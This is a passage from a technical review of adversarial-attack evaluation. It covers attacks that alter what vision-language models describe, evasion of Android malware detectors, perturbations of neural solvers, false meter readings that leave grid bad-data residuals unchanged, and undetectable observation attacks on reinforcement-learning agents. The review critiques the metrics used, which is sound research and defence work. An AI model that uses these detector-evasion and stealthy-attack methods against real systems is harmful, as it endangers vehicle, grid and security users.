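This rate measures only the attacked model's description of the photograph. Whether a person still sees the same things in the photograph depends, as before, on the pixel budget. The rate is also coarse, since a model that moves the cup from the table to the shelf in its description still scores 100%. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only whether objects are present, not where they are or how they relate to one another. Inventing ten objects wouldn't lower the score either, because the denominator counts only the original ones. Removing an object does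 lower it, because the target is one of the originals. A perfect removal from a description of four objects scores 75%, while a perfect addition scores 100%, which may explain part of the difference between the last two rows.

For driving and robot tasks, the researchers did not calculate a preservation rate, because these systems don't describe every object they see. They counted an attack as successful if the decision suited the falsified scene, such as braking for a pedestrian who wasn't there. The new attacks succeeded in 71.5% to 80.8% of cases on two driving datasets, compared with 14.3% to 19.5% for the earlier ones. On a robot arm, the new attacks succeeded in 68.8% and 64.5% of cases. This definition favours selective attacks, since an attack counts as a failure if it makes the car report an error and make no decision.

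As a proxy for preservation, the researchers compared the wording of the outputs with and without the attack. On the driving datasets, the new attacks scored about 0.5 and the earlier ones about 0.25, where 1 means identical meaning. But sentences with similar wording can describe very different decisions, such as "the vehicle should go straight" and "the vehicle should turn left". The evidence that the rest of the scene is preserved therefore comes mainly from descriptions of still images.

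Any encoder used as φ can give the same output for inputs with different content, like the classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues, which assigned identical probabilities to two different pictures. It can also change its output when the content is the same, which is the weakness that *ADVEDM* exploits. So a match between φ(x′) and φ(x) shows only that one network treats the two inputs alike. A second, unrelated network would be a better check than the model under attack, but the results on commercial models suggest that networks make some of the same errors.

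### Tests for software that must still work

Evaluators can test programs by running them, which they can't do with photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions an attack on a malware detector must meet to produce a working program. The detector's input is a feature vector rather than the program itself. A feature vector is a list of numbers that might record which permissions an app requests and which web addresses it contains.

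Many earlier attacks altered only the feature vector, which can change in ways that no program can match. Adding one function call to a program, for example, also requires valid parameters and any imports the call depends on, and each addition may alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. They prove that an attack on the program exists only if an attack on the vector exists under constraints that every real program meets. Ruling out all such attacks on the vector would therefore rule out attacks on the program, but finding one doesn't show that a corresponding program exists.

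Let z be the original program and z′ the altered one. Pierazzi and colleagues ask designers to state four constraints in advance:

- Available transformations: the edits that the attacker can make, for instance adding code but not deleting it.
- Preserved semantics: z and z′ give the same result on every test in a suite Υ.
- Plausibility: z′ passes every test in a set Π, usually applied by people, of whether it looks like a genuine program.
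- Robustness to preprocessing: A(z′) = z′ for every operation A in a set Λ that a defender might apply before classification, such as deleting unused code.

In the formula for admissible changes, φ(x′) = φ(x) represents preserved semantics, and the available transformations help define the feasible set F. The formula has no terms for plausibility or preprocessing. It does include a distance budget, but Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this matters less for software. Added code that doesn't change what a program does preserves its meaning, however large the addition.

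Designers in other fields have filled in the same four entries differently. For images, they usually rely on a distance limit to preserve both meaning and plausibility. For malicious PDF files, one group ran the altered file in an isolated environment and checked that it still produced the harmful network activity. Another group disguised the authorship of source code with edits that can't change what the code does, then asked developers whether the result looked human-written.

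The definition of preserved semantics uses a test suite because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. If a reliable test gives different results for two programs, their behaviour differs, but programs that pass every test may still differ in ways the suite doesn't cover. The designer also has to choose tests that reflect what they mean by the same behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues did not allow the attack to register an app to open PDF files, even though the app's original functions would still have worked. A user who later opened a PDF could have chosen the app and started code that wasn't in the original.

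For their own attack on Android malware detectors, the researchers relied mostly on an argument rather than a detailed test suite. The attack adds pieces of harmless apps to a malicious one and keeps the added code from running, so the malicious behaviour should be unaffected. They then ran a smoke test, installing and starting each altered app in an emulator, and acknowledged that this couldn't explore every path through the app. They reported that every altered app evaded both detectors they tested, excluding apps on which their editing software raised an error.

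In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) retested this attack with a stricter test suite. They ran the original and altered versions of each app on a physical phone for four minutes each, using a program that explored the screens the same way both times. An altered app passed if it had no fatal error, never ran its added code, and called every monitored system function that the original called. With the published code, they could build only 4 of 100 apps against one detector and none against the other, so they made two repairs. The last two rows give the results for ADE, another attack from 2020, and for the new attack they propose.

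| Attack | Passed the smoke test | Ran without errors | Made the same monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| After one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| After two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| New attack | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The discussion of these results gives 38 instead of 32 for the twice-repaired attack. Whichever figure is right, all 100 apps passed a smoke test, yet behaviour had changed in at least 12 of the 50 that the researchers examined further.

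Unused code can still matter because Android checks an app's code before running it, including code the app will never use. Android rejected some of the code the attack had added. After the second repair, the apps started, but the conditions that kept the added code from running still seem to have influenced which calls some of the apps made.

The comparison isn't entirely neutral, since Scano and colleagues were promoting a competing attack. They also found that the older attack was sensitive to the software versions used to build the apps, so it may have worked better in its original tests than the retest suggests.

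Their suite can miss changes in behaviour. Harmful behaviour that starts after an hour would not show up in four minutes, and comparing which functions appear could miss a change in their order. The suite can also reject a faithful copy. Two of the new attack's four failures were apps that broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them unchanged. In the other two, the recording software could not trace all the calls.

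Accounting for such failures lowers the attack success rate. AdvDroidZero, an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector's internals, evaded one detector with 84% of its apps. Scano and colleagues estimated a rate of 48% after accounting for altered apps that no longer worked. They multiplied the original rate by the average share of working apps, which assumes that apps that evade the detector break as often as the rest.

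### Answers fixed by proof

In some mathematical problems, a designer can prove how a chosen change affects the correct answer. Geisler and colleagues (2022) apply this approach to neural solvers, which are networks that learn to solve problems such as the following two.

A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a whole formula true. Take the formula

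(a or b) and (not a or c).

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must be true. Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies the formula. Suppose the attacker adds the clause (not b or not c). Because b is false, the same solution satisfies the new clause, so the longer formula is also satisfiable. The attacker can add any number of clauses this way, as long as the known solution satisfies all of them. If a solver then returns "unsatisfiable", the attacker knows it is wrong without having to solve the new formula.

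The proof shows only that the attack preserves satisfiability. The short formula has four solutions and the longer one has two. Setting all three variables to true satisfies the short formula but not the longer one, so a solver that returned this assignment for the short formula must give a different one after the attack. φ can return "satisfiable" if the task is a yes-or-no question, but if the solver must produce an assignment, the attack changes the set of correct answers.

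The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose that distances are measured in straight lines and that the shortest tour has length L and goes directly from city P to city Q. If the attacker adds a city Z on the line between P and Q, the optimal length is still L. The old tour already passes through Z, so it is also a tour of the enlarged set. No tour of the enlarged set can be shorter, because skipping Z never lengthens a tour and every tour of the original cities has length at least L.

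Whether the old answer is still correct after a perturbation depends on what the task asks for. If four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high, the shortest tour follows the edges and has length 14. If the attacker adds a fifth city anywhere on an edge, the shortest length is still 14, so a solver that reports 15 is wrong. But if the task asks for the route, the old list of four cities is now wrong because it leaves out the fifth.

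These proofs need no human judge and allow changes of any size, but they hold only if the formula's solution is correct and the tour is optimal. The solution is easy to check, but on a large map it is much harder to check that a tour is optimal. If the designer mistook the rectangle's tour of length 16, which crosses the middle, for the best one, adding a city to one of its legs would prove only that the shortest tour has length at most 16.

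The rules for distance also matter. If a program rounds every distance to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, and the attacker splits a leg of length 3 in the middle, each half rounds from 1.5 to 2. The route along that leg then has length 4 instead of 3, so the proof no longer applies.

A designer can usually prove that a change preserves the correct answer only when the problem has exact definitions. No comparable theorem exists for "the photograph still shows a cat". Even where a proof exists, it covers only the changes for which someone has found an argument, so a solver that gets all of those right may still fail on others.

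### An invariant that hides an attack

A quantity can also stay provably constant while a system goes badly wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) give an example from electricity grids. Operators can't measure the full state of a grid directly, so they estimate it from many meter readings. In a linear model the readings are

z = Hx + e,

where x is the true state, H is a known matrix that gives the readings each state should produce, and e is measurement error. For equally accurate meters, the usual least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. As a check for faulty meters, operators compute the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. A large residual raises an alarm.

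Suppose that an attacker changes the readings from z to z + Hc, for some vector c. The new estimate and the new residual are

x̂′ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate moves by exactly c and the residual doesn't move at all.

Suppose the state is a single number x, and two meters should read x and 2x. If they read 5 and 10.5, the estimate is 5.2 and the residuals are −0.2 and 0.1. An attacker who adds 1 to the first reading and 2 to the second raises the estimate to 6.2 without changing the residuals. Adding 1 to the first reading alone raises the estimate only to 5.4 and triples the size of both residuals, to 0.6 and −0.3.

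The invariants for formulas and tours concern the right answer, whereas the residual measures whether the readings agree with one another. A consistent set of false readings agrees as well as a true one, so an unchanged residual explains why the attack doesn't trigger the alarm but doesn't show that the estimate is still correct. The right answer stays the same here because the attacker altered only the readings, not the state of the grid. An evaluator who used the residual as φ would accept this attack as admissible, and would also accept a real change in the grid from x to x + c, after which the new estimate would be right.

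### Must an attack preserve meaning or look plausible?

Researchers disagree about which of these constraints an attack has to meet. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations in which an attacker's change must be too small to notice, and they report finding "no compelling example where imperceptibility is required" (quoted by Scano and colleagues).

Scano and colleagues extend this argument to software. They keep the requirement that an altered app must still do what it did, but reject two of the four constraints as strict requirements. They argue that an app meant to get past an automatic detector needn't look normal to a human analyst, since deceiving the analyst is a separate goal. They add that nobody has tested whether the apps earlier researchers called plausible look plausible to people. They also argue that an attack needn't survive preprocessing, because finding unused code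 reliably is harder than earlier work suggests and no machine-learning malware detector does it yet. The next generation of detectors could change that, and an attack that can't survive a simple clean-up step would then stop working.

Studies of attacks on tabular data also disagree about what "meaning" refers to. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, all of which measured how often the attack worked. Of these, 44 considered feasibility and 11 considered plausibility, but only 6 considered whether the altered row kept its meaning. Here, meaning is the row's correct class, but some of the other studies use the word for correlations between fields. Studies also often enforced feasibility only in part. Thirteen respected all three limits that the review looked for: fields that can't change, the permitted values of each field, and the relationships between fields.

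The review illustrates the risk with a loan application in which the attacker changes "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field changes, which is the smallest possible change by one common measure, but the applicant is now a greater credit risk and the bank may be right to refuse the loan. A study that counts the refusal as a successful attack may therefore be recording a correct decision as an error.

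Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, argue that preserving meaning is the wrong requirement for such data and can be counterproductive. They consider a threat real whenever an attacker reaches their goal through a feasible change, even if that change alters the right answer. The review also describes a narrower objection to plausibility from Gressel and colleagues, who argue that evaluators should judge the original object, such as a web page, because a change that looks large in a list of features may be unremarkable on the page.

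Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "valid" for two claims that need different constraints. The first is that an attacker could make the perturbation and benefit from it, and the second is that the model gives wrong answers.

Suppose a woman pays off her credit card the day before she applies for a loan, and the model approves an application it would otherwise have refused. If the payment really makes her a better risk, she has reached her goal without the model making a mistake. Kireev and colleagues could count the payment as a feasible way to influence the bank, but it can't count towards the model's error rate. Now suppose she instead moves the debt to her brother's card and secretly keeps paying it. The model receives the same row as in the first case, but her risk is as high as before, so the approval is an error. To distinguish the two cases, φ has to describe the applicant's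 actual circumstances, and an evaluator who has only the table can't apply it.

The altered apps show that the two claims depend on different constraints among the four. If an app no longer does anything harmful, a detector that calls it harmless may be right, so measuring error requires preserved semantics. If the app still steals data but looks odd to an analyst, the detector is still wrong, and the oddness protects people only if an analyst looks at the app. A step that deletes unused code could likewise stop the attack in a real defence, but the detector's error on the unprocessed app is still an error.

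Feasibility can affect both whether an applicant could carry out an attack and whether the attack reveals a weakness in the model. An applicant can't change her date of birth, so she couldn't carry out an attack that alters it. But the altered row may describe another possible applicant, in which case a wrong decision about it is a real weakness in the model. A row whose total debt is smaller than one of its parts can't describe anyone, so there is no correct decision to compare with the model's output.

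The unchanged residual in the electricity grid supports only the claim about the threat, which is that the usual alarm would not detect the false readings. To show that the estimate is wrong, the evaluator needs the true state of the grid. This is easy to obtain in a simulation, but in a working grid it is what the operator is trying to estimate.

A measure of harm can sometimes serve both purposes. One study in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues measured an attack's success by the money a bank loses. This measure counts only loans to borrowers who will not repay, and it counts them even if the altered application looks strange. The evaluator still needs a label oracle to know who would have repaid.

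## When does a false observation leave the correct action unchanged?

The false meter readings did not change the electricity grid, but an operator who acted on them soon would. Any agent that acts on falsified observations is in the same position. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a model of this problem that much later work uses.

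An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. A policy π chooses the actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less. The adversarial version adds an attacker ν. When the true state is s, the agent sees ν(s) and draws its action a from π(· | ν(s)), but the next state still comes from p(· | s, a). In one example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall, although the route would have been safe from the reported position.

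The attacker must choose ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), which usually contains states close to s, such as those within a sensor's margin of error. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become trivial without such a limit.

If φ applies to the world, every observation attack satisfies φ(x′) = φ(x), even one that shows the agent a black screen, because the attacker never changes s. The evaluator can use this condition to identify the correct action, which is the best one in s, but the condition doesn't exclude any attack. A separate condition, B(s) in this model, has to limit what the agent sees.

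An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that both properties can fail under attack. Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The attacker makes the first state look like the second and the other two look like the first. The policy then takes the wrong action in every state and earns no reward, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some.

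### The goal at zero

Suppose a robot on a straight track from −1 to +1 has to stop at 0. It moves in very small steps, and before each one it can choose to go left, go right or stay. The attacker may shift the robot's position reading by up to ε = 0.2.

When the robot is at +0.3, the permitted readings run from +0.1 to +0.5. Going left is the best action at every position in that range, so a robot that does anything else has made a mistake whichever reading it received. When the robot is at +0.1, the permitted readings run from −0.1 to +0.3. If it reads −0.1 and acts on it, it goes right, away from the goal.

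Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, define a set that separates these two cases. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The intrinsic neighbourhood of s is

B\*(s) = { s′ ∈ B(s) : the action that maximises Q\*(s′, ·) also maximises Q\*(s, ·) }.

This set contains the permitted observations that have the same best action as the true state. When the true state is +0.3, the set is all of B(s), but when the true state is +0.1, it contains only the readings above 0.

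Li and colleagues first assumed that the two sets are equal for every state. A longer version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces this assumption with the requirement that the attacker stay inside the intrinsic neighbourhood. In both versions, the policy that is best without an attacker is also best under attack. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the best action for the state the agent sees is also best for the state it is in.

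Trained agents still fail under such attacks because they only approximate Q\*. Suppose the robot chooses correctly except in intervals 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.1 apart along the track. It is right at 99.9% of positions, yet from any position an attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift the reading into one of these intervals. Li and colleagues prove that a small average error in the agent's estimate of Q\* can still let an attacker cause mistakes from almost every state. In a case they construct, limiting the largest error instead confines the vulnerable states to a set of size about 2ε. They use this result to justify a training method, CAR-DQN. A failure from +0.3 is therefore an ordinary sensitivity-based error that better training can remove.

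Zhang and colleagues instead train the policy to act alike on all the observations in B(s). They prove that an attack can reduce the return by at most α times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities in s and in a permitted observation. The guarantee is loose because α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if those probabilities differ by less than about 1%. Acting alike is also the wrong aim near the goal, because a robot that does the same thing at every reading from −0.1 to +0.3 will take the wrong action when some of those readings are true. This is the same trade-off already seen for norm balls around images.

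### How rare are the exceptions?

The intrinsic neighbourhood differs from the full one on a fifth of the track, at positions between −0.2 and +0.2. Li and colleagues argue that such states are very rare in complex environments. They prove that every such state lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where Q\* jumps in a way that changes the best action.

The 2024 version of the theorem assumes that Q\* is continuous almost everywhere, meaning that the states where it jumps have zero volume. Li and colleagues expect this to hold in control tasks that follow smooth physical laws, where Q\* has no jumps, and in many tasks with sparse rewards. They also expect few ties. From these expectations, they estimate that the exceptional states have a volume of roughly εᵈ in a d-dimensional state space.

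The εᵈ estimate is right for isolated points, but isolated points can't separate one region of a plane from another. If a robot in a square room should turn left in one half and right in the other, and Q\* is continuous, the two actions tie along the whole dividing line. In a room 1 metre wide, the states within ε = 0.01 metres of that line cover 2% of the floor, and halving ε only halves that area. The εᵈ estimate would give 0.01%, and halving ε would divide it by four.

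In high dimensions, nearly all states can be close to a boundary, even though the boundary itself has no volume. Suppose an image has 84 by 84 pixels, each with a random brightness from 0 to 1, and the best action depends on whether the average brightness exceeds one half. The average of 7,056 random pixels is almost always within 0.02 of one half, so an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse the best action for practically every image. This example shows only that such cases are possible, since real camera frames are nothing like random noise.

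Volume is also a poor measure of how much the exceptional states matter. The robot has to stop at 0, so every successful trip ends among these states, and an attacker can wait until the robot reaches them.

Mistakes near the boundary may do little harm, however. If Q\* is continuous, two actions that tie at the boundary have almost the same value nearby, and one wrong step on the track delays the robot by about two steps. False readings at every step can still hold the robot 0.2 from the goal, because at +0.2 the attacker can show 0 and the robot stays where it is. Whether this counts as failure depends on the success predicate. If the robot starts farther out, the attacker can keep it from coming within 0.05 of the goal but not from coming within 0.25, because beyond 0.2 every permitted reading still sends the robot toward the goal. Where Q\* jumps, as it does for a car beside a wall, a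 single wrong action may do great harm.

### What earlier readings reveal

So far the robot has judged each observation alone. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) also use earlier observations. Their agent keeps a set of all the states it could be in. After each action, it replaces these with the states that could follow, then discards any that are too far from the new observation. It chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the remaining states.

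A misleading observation can be harmless if the robot combines it with earlier ones. Suppose the robot is at +0.2 and the attacker shows +0.4. A robot that knows ε = 0.2 can conclude that it is between +0.2 and +0.6. It then drives 0.1 to the left, which puts it between +0.1 and +0.5. The attacker next shows −0.1, which is possible only from positions between −0.3 and +0.1. The two ranges share only +0.1, so the robot can infer its exact position even from the most misleading reading.

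The reading of −0.1 lies outside the intrinsic neighbourhood of +0.1, yet the agent had enough information to act correctly. The intrinsic neighbourhood is therefore too strict a test of whether an agent could have acted correctly. Sun and Zheng can track the set exactly only in small environments. For images, they approximate it with neural networks, and they leave open how well an attacker could manipulate the agent's beliefs.

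### False scenes that look real

An attacker who wants to mislead an agent with a memory has to make each false observation fit the ones before it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, SHIFT, for agents that see images. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a neural network that produces an image by removing noise in stages, to generate plausible frames that lead the agent to a bad action.

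The two versions of SHIFT alter what a car sees as it approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the view unchanged, while SHIFT-I shows a journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. The car should brake in both cases, because the pedestrian is still there. If φ applies to the world, the attack leaves the facts and the task unchanged, but if φ applies to the observation, the attack changes the most important fact, whether a pedestrian is ahead. The same choice of φ arises when an attacker alters a picture that shows a robot its goal.

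Sun and colleagues describe what such an attack should achieve in five definitions:

- A *valid* state is one that some policy could reach from the start.
- A *realistic* state is within a distance δ₁ of a valid one.
- A false state is *semantics-changing* if a valid state closest to it differs from the true state.
- It is *history-aligned* if a valid state closest to it could follow, with probability above zero, from the last k observations.
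- The observations are *trajectory-faithful* if the distances between the last k of them and the true states add up to at most δ₂.

The third definition is much broader than its name suggests. Every position on the track is valid, so a reading of +0.31 when the true position is +0.3 counts as semantics-changing, even though the best action is the same. Testing whether the apparent best action has changed would require the intrinsic neighbourhood or something like it.

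The sum in the last definition stops at the observation before the current one, so after k true frames the agent's observations count as faithful whatever the next frame contains. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by comparing the current false frame with the true one.

### How much reward the agents lost

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. They attacked an undefended agent and five defences. Three of the defences, including CAR-DQN, change how the agent learns. The other two, DP-DQN and DMBP, use diffusion models to estimate the true frame. DP-DQN also uses Sun and Zheng's cautious method of choosing actions. The table shows average scores over ten runs for DP-DQN and DMBP, with an attack at every step. The clean scores are those of the undefended agent.

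| Environment | No attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 220 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116.4 | −303.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Most scores fell by more than half. The main exception was Freeway, a game in which the player crosses a busy road, where three of the four scores fell by 35% to 44%. The Doom scores under SHIFT-O varied widely between runs.

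In another test on Pong, with a different type of agent protected by DMBP, an ordinary attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 reduced the score only from 21.0 to 20.8, while SHIFT-O reduced it to −12.3. Sun and colleagues explain that the defence can recover the true frame after older attacks because they leave the ball where it is relative to the paddles, whereas SHIFT can move it.

The researchers also limited the attacks to the quarter of steps at which the best and worst actions differed most in value. SHIFT-O then did little damage to the two diffusion defences in Doom, where they scored 64.0 and 65.4, but they still lost heavily in Pong, with scores of −9.2 and −9.8. SHIFT-I remained nearly as harmful as before in most of the tests, but the limit is not equivalent for the two methods. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame, whereas SHIFT-I continues its imagined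 sequence of frames, so the agent never sees a true one.

### How well the attacks stayed hidden

The next table compares SHIFT with older attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. PGD is a standard attack that stays within a pixel budget, and the rotation attack turns the whole picture by one degree. Reconstruction error measures how unusual a frame is, using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal frames. Frame change measures how much brightness has to move to turn one false frame into the next. SSIM and LPIPS compare the false frame with the true one, and identical frames score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

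| Attack | Score | Reconstruction error | Frame change (×10⁻³) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Rotation | 27.2 | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

SHIFT's low reconstruction errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attack uses the same autoencoder to make its frames more realistic. A detector that the attack doesn't use would be a better test. SSIM and LPIPS don't have this problem, but they compare whole frames. A car or a pedestrian may occupy only a few of a frame's 7,056 pixels, so SHIFT-O can remove the one object that matters and still score 0.999.

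Frame change is a poor proxy for history alignment. An attacker who froze the video would get the best possible score, a distance of 0 between frames, even though a frozen picture is obviously wrong once the agent has moved.

Two automatic detectors based on frame change missed both versions of SHIFT, the rotation and the smaller PGD attack. A third detector, DIRE, looks for images made by diffusion models. It flagged over 95% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and Freeway but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's frames. Sun and colleagues call this an initial investigation, and they trained the detector on ordinary generated frames, not SHIFT's.

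### Can an attack have only two of the three properties?

Sun and colleagues describe a "fundamental trilemma" among changing semantics, aligning with history and staying faithful to the true trajectory. Small pixel attacks have the last two properties but don't change what the image shows. SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I both change what it shows. SHIFT-O stays close to the true trajectory, but objects vanish suddenly, which is inconsistent with earlier observations. SHIFT-I is consistent with earlier observations but can drift far from the true trajectory.

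This describes current methods, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether another attack could satisfy all three properties better. On the track, an attacker can satisfy all three by subtracting 0.2 from every reading, starting with the first, if δ₂ allows k errors of that size. At +0.1 the robot reads −0.1 and goes right, and at +0.2 it reads 0 and stops. Each reading is a valid position that follows from the one before, the robot is wrong about which side of the goal it is on, and no reading is off by more than 0.2.

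If the robot reads its true position of +0.1 and then, after one tiny step, reads −0.1, it can detect that something is wrong. A large false change will show up as a jump unless the attack begins with the first observation or the change could pass for one of the environment's own random events. The strength of the trilemma therefore depends on how predictable the environment is and when the attack starts.

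The experiments give the claim little support. SHIFT-O has the best SSIM and LPIPS of the attacks compared, and its frame change of 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.3, is hard to distinguish from the rotation's 0.80. By these measures, it changes semantics without any trade-off. Sun and colleagues correctly point out that no attack is best on every measure, but this is a much weaker claim than a trilemma. The sudden disappearances that they expect to make SHIFT-O detectable may well be real, but frame change is too crude a measure to detect them.

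### Attacks that leave no trace

History alignment requires only that each observation be possible. A coin that lands heads a hundred times in a row passes this test at every toss. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a stricter one, which compares how often the agent sees each sequence of events with and without an attacker. Let ρ(τ) be the probability of a record τ of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ_ν(τ) its probability under the attack ν. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

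KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = Σ ρ(τ) log [ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ)] ≤ κ.

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Franzmeyer and colleagues write the limit as ε, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the perturbation budget. The perturbation budget limits how far an observation can be from the truth, while κ limits how easily the agent can detect an attack. If κ = 0 and the attack still changes something, Franzmeyer and colleagues call it a perfect illusory attack. A detector that uses only the agent's observations and actions can't detect a perfect illusory attack any better than by guessing.

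The simplest example lasts one step. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The divergence between the attacked and normal distributions of observations is about 0.23 per episode, so a typical run of 20 attacked episodes is about 100 times as likely under the attack as without it.

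A perfect illusory attack always shows state 1 as state 2, and shows state 2 as state 1 half the time. The agent sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without the attack, but its expected return falls to 1/6.

The attack does not change how often the agent sees each observation, but it shows the agent the wrong state in two out of three episodes. Keeping the frequencies unchanged only hides the attack, as the unchanged residual does in the electricity grid. The task stays the same because the attacker does not change the true state.

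The guarantee also depends on Franzmeyer and colleagues' assumption that the agent can't check its rewards while acting. An agent that saw its rewards would soon notice that their average had fallen from 1 to 1/6. On larger control tasks, where the researchers allowed κ above 0, the attacks were much harder for automatic detectors to find than earlier attacks, and a small study suggested that people also found them harder to detect. Sun and colleagues add that the method doesn't scale to images.

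### What does failure prove if the agent couldn't have known?

An agent that can't detect an attack may still be able to get a higher return with a different policy. The returns in the one-step example are consistent with a reward of 2 for a correct choice in state 1, ½ for a correct choice in state 2, and 0 for a wrong choice in either state. We can use these rewards to calculate how other policies would have done.

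| Policy | No attack | Always the wrong state | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Assume the other state | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Always act as if in state 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last policy ignores its observations, so no observation attack can affect it. No policy can guarantee more than 2/3, because an attacker could show state 1 at random in a third of episodes. This attack would be undetectable, and the observations would carry no information about the true state. An undetectable attacker could therefore force the drop from 1 to 2/3 on any policy. The rest of the drop, from 2/3 to 1/6, results from trusting the observations.

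A designer who expects attacks to be rare may reasonably choose a policy that relies on the observations, even though it fails under the illusory attack. Ignoring the observations reduces the return by a third when there is no attack, and is the better choice only if the attack occurs in more than 40% of episodes.

On the track, the result depends on what the robot knows and on its task. Suppose the robot starts at either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker shows 0 in both cases, then reports the robot's movements accurately. Every reading is within ε of the truth, and the two starts produce identical records. To stop within 0.05 of the goal, the robot must go left from one start and right from the other, so no policy is guaranteed to succeed from both. A robot that chooses a side at random can succeed half the time. So there may be no single policy that is best from every state, although Sun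 and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues showing that one can optimise the expected return if the starting probabilities are known.

If the robot knows that it started at +0.1, it can ignore the readings and drive 0.1 to the left. If it only has to pass over 0, it can go right until it reads +0.2 and then left until it reads −0.2, which takes it across the goal from either start. In this second case the robot still can't tell where it started, but a failure would be its own fault. An evaluator therefore has to check whether one course of action would have worked in every state that fits the record, even if the agent couldn't have identified the true state. Limiting how much return an attack may remove doesn't guarantee that such a course of action exists, unless an agent that sees only the false observations can obtain the remaining return.

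The reward losses under SHIFT mix several kinds of failure. When SHIFT-O attacks a quarter of the frames in Pong, the agent still sees the ball's true position in the other three-quarters, and a player who kept track of it should be able to cope with most of the false frames. The heavy losses of the two diffusion defences, which use the last four frames, are therefore fairly good evidence of a weakness. The undefended agent sees only one frame at a time, so it can't compare a false frame with earlier ones. Under SHIFT-I, the agent may have no true information about the game from the first attack onwards. The larger losses under SHIFT-I don't show that it exposes worse decisions, because even an excellent player might lose if the frames showed a different game.

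To separate these causes, an evaluator would need to know the best return that any agent could guarantee from the same observations. Sun and colleagues don't report this figure, and nobody knows how to calculate it exactly for image-based games. Their results do show that a system that relies on one camera feed is unsafe if an attacker controls that feed. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that software defences may not be enough and that designers may have to protect the hardware as well. A switch under the track at position 0, wired separately from the position sensor, would let the robot recognise the goal whatever the attacker showed it.

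## Which altered trajectories could a real vehicle drive?

An attacker can also mislead an agent without tampering with its sensors, by moving unusually within their view. A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds, largely from how they have just moved. If another driver swerves slightly, the car may predict a lane change and brake hard. This is an environment attack because the car's sensors record the swerve correctly.

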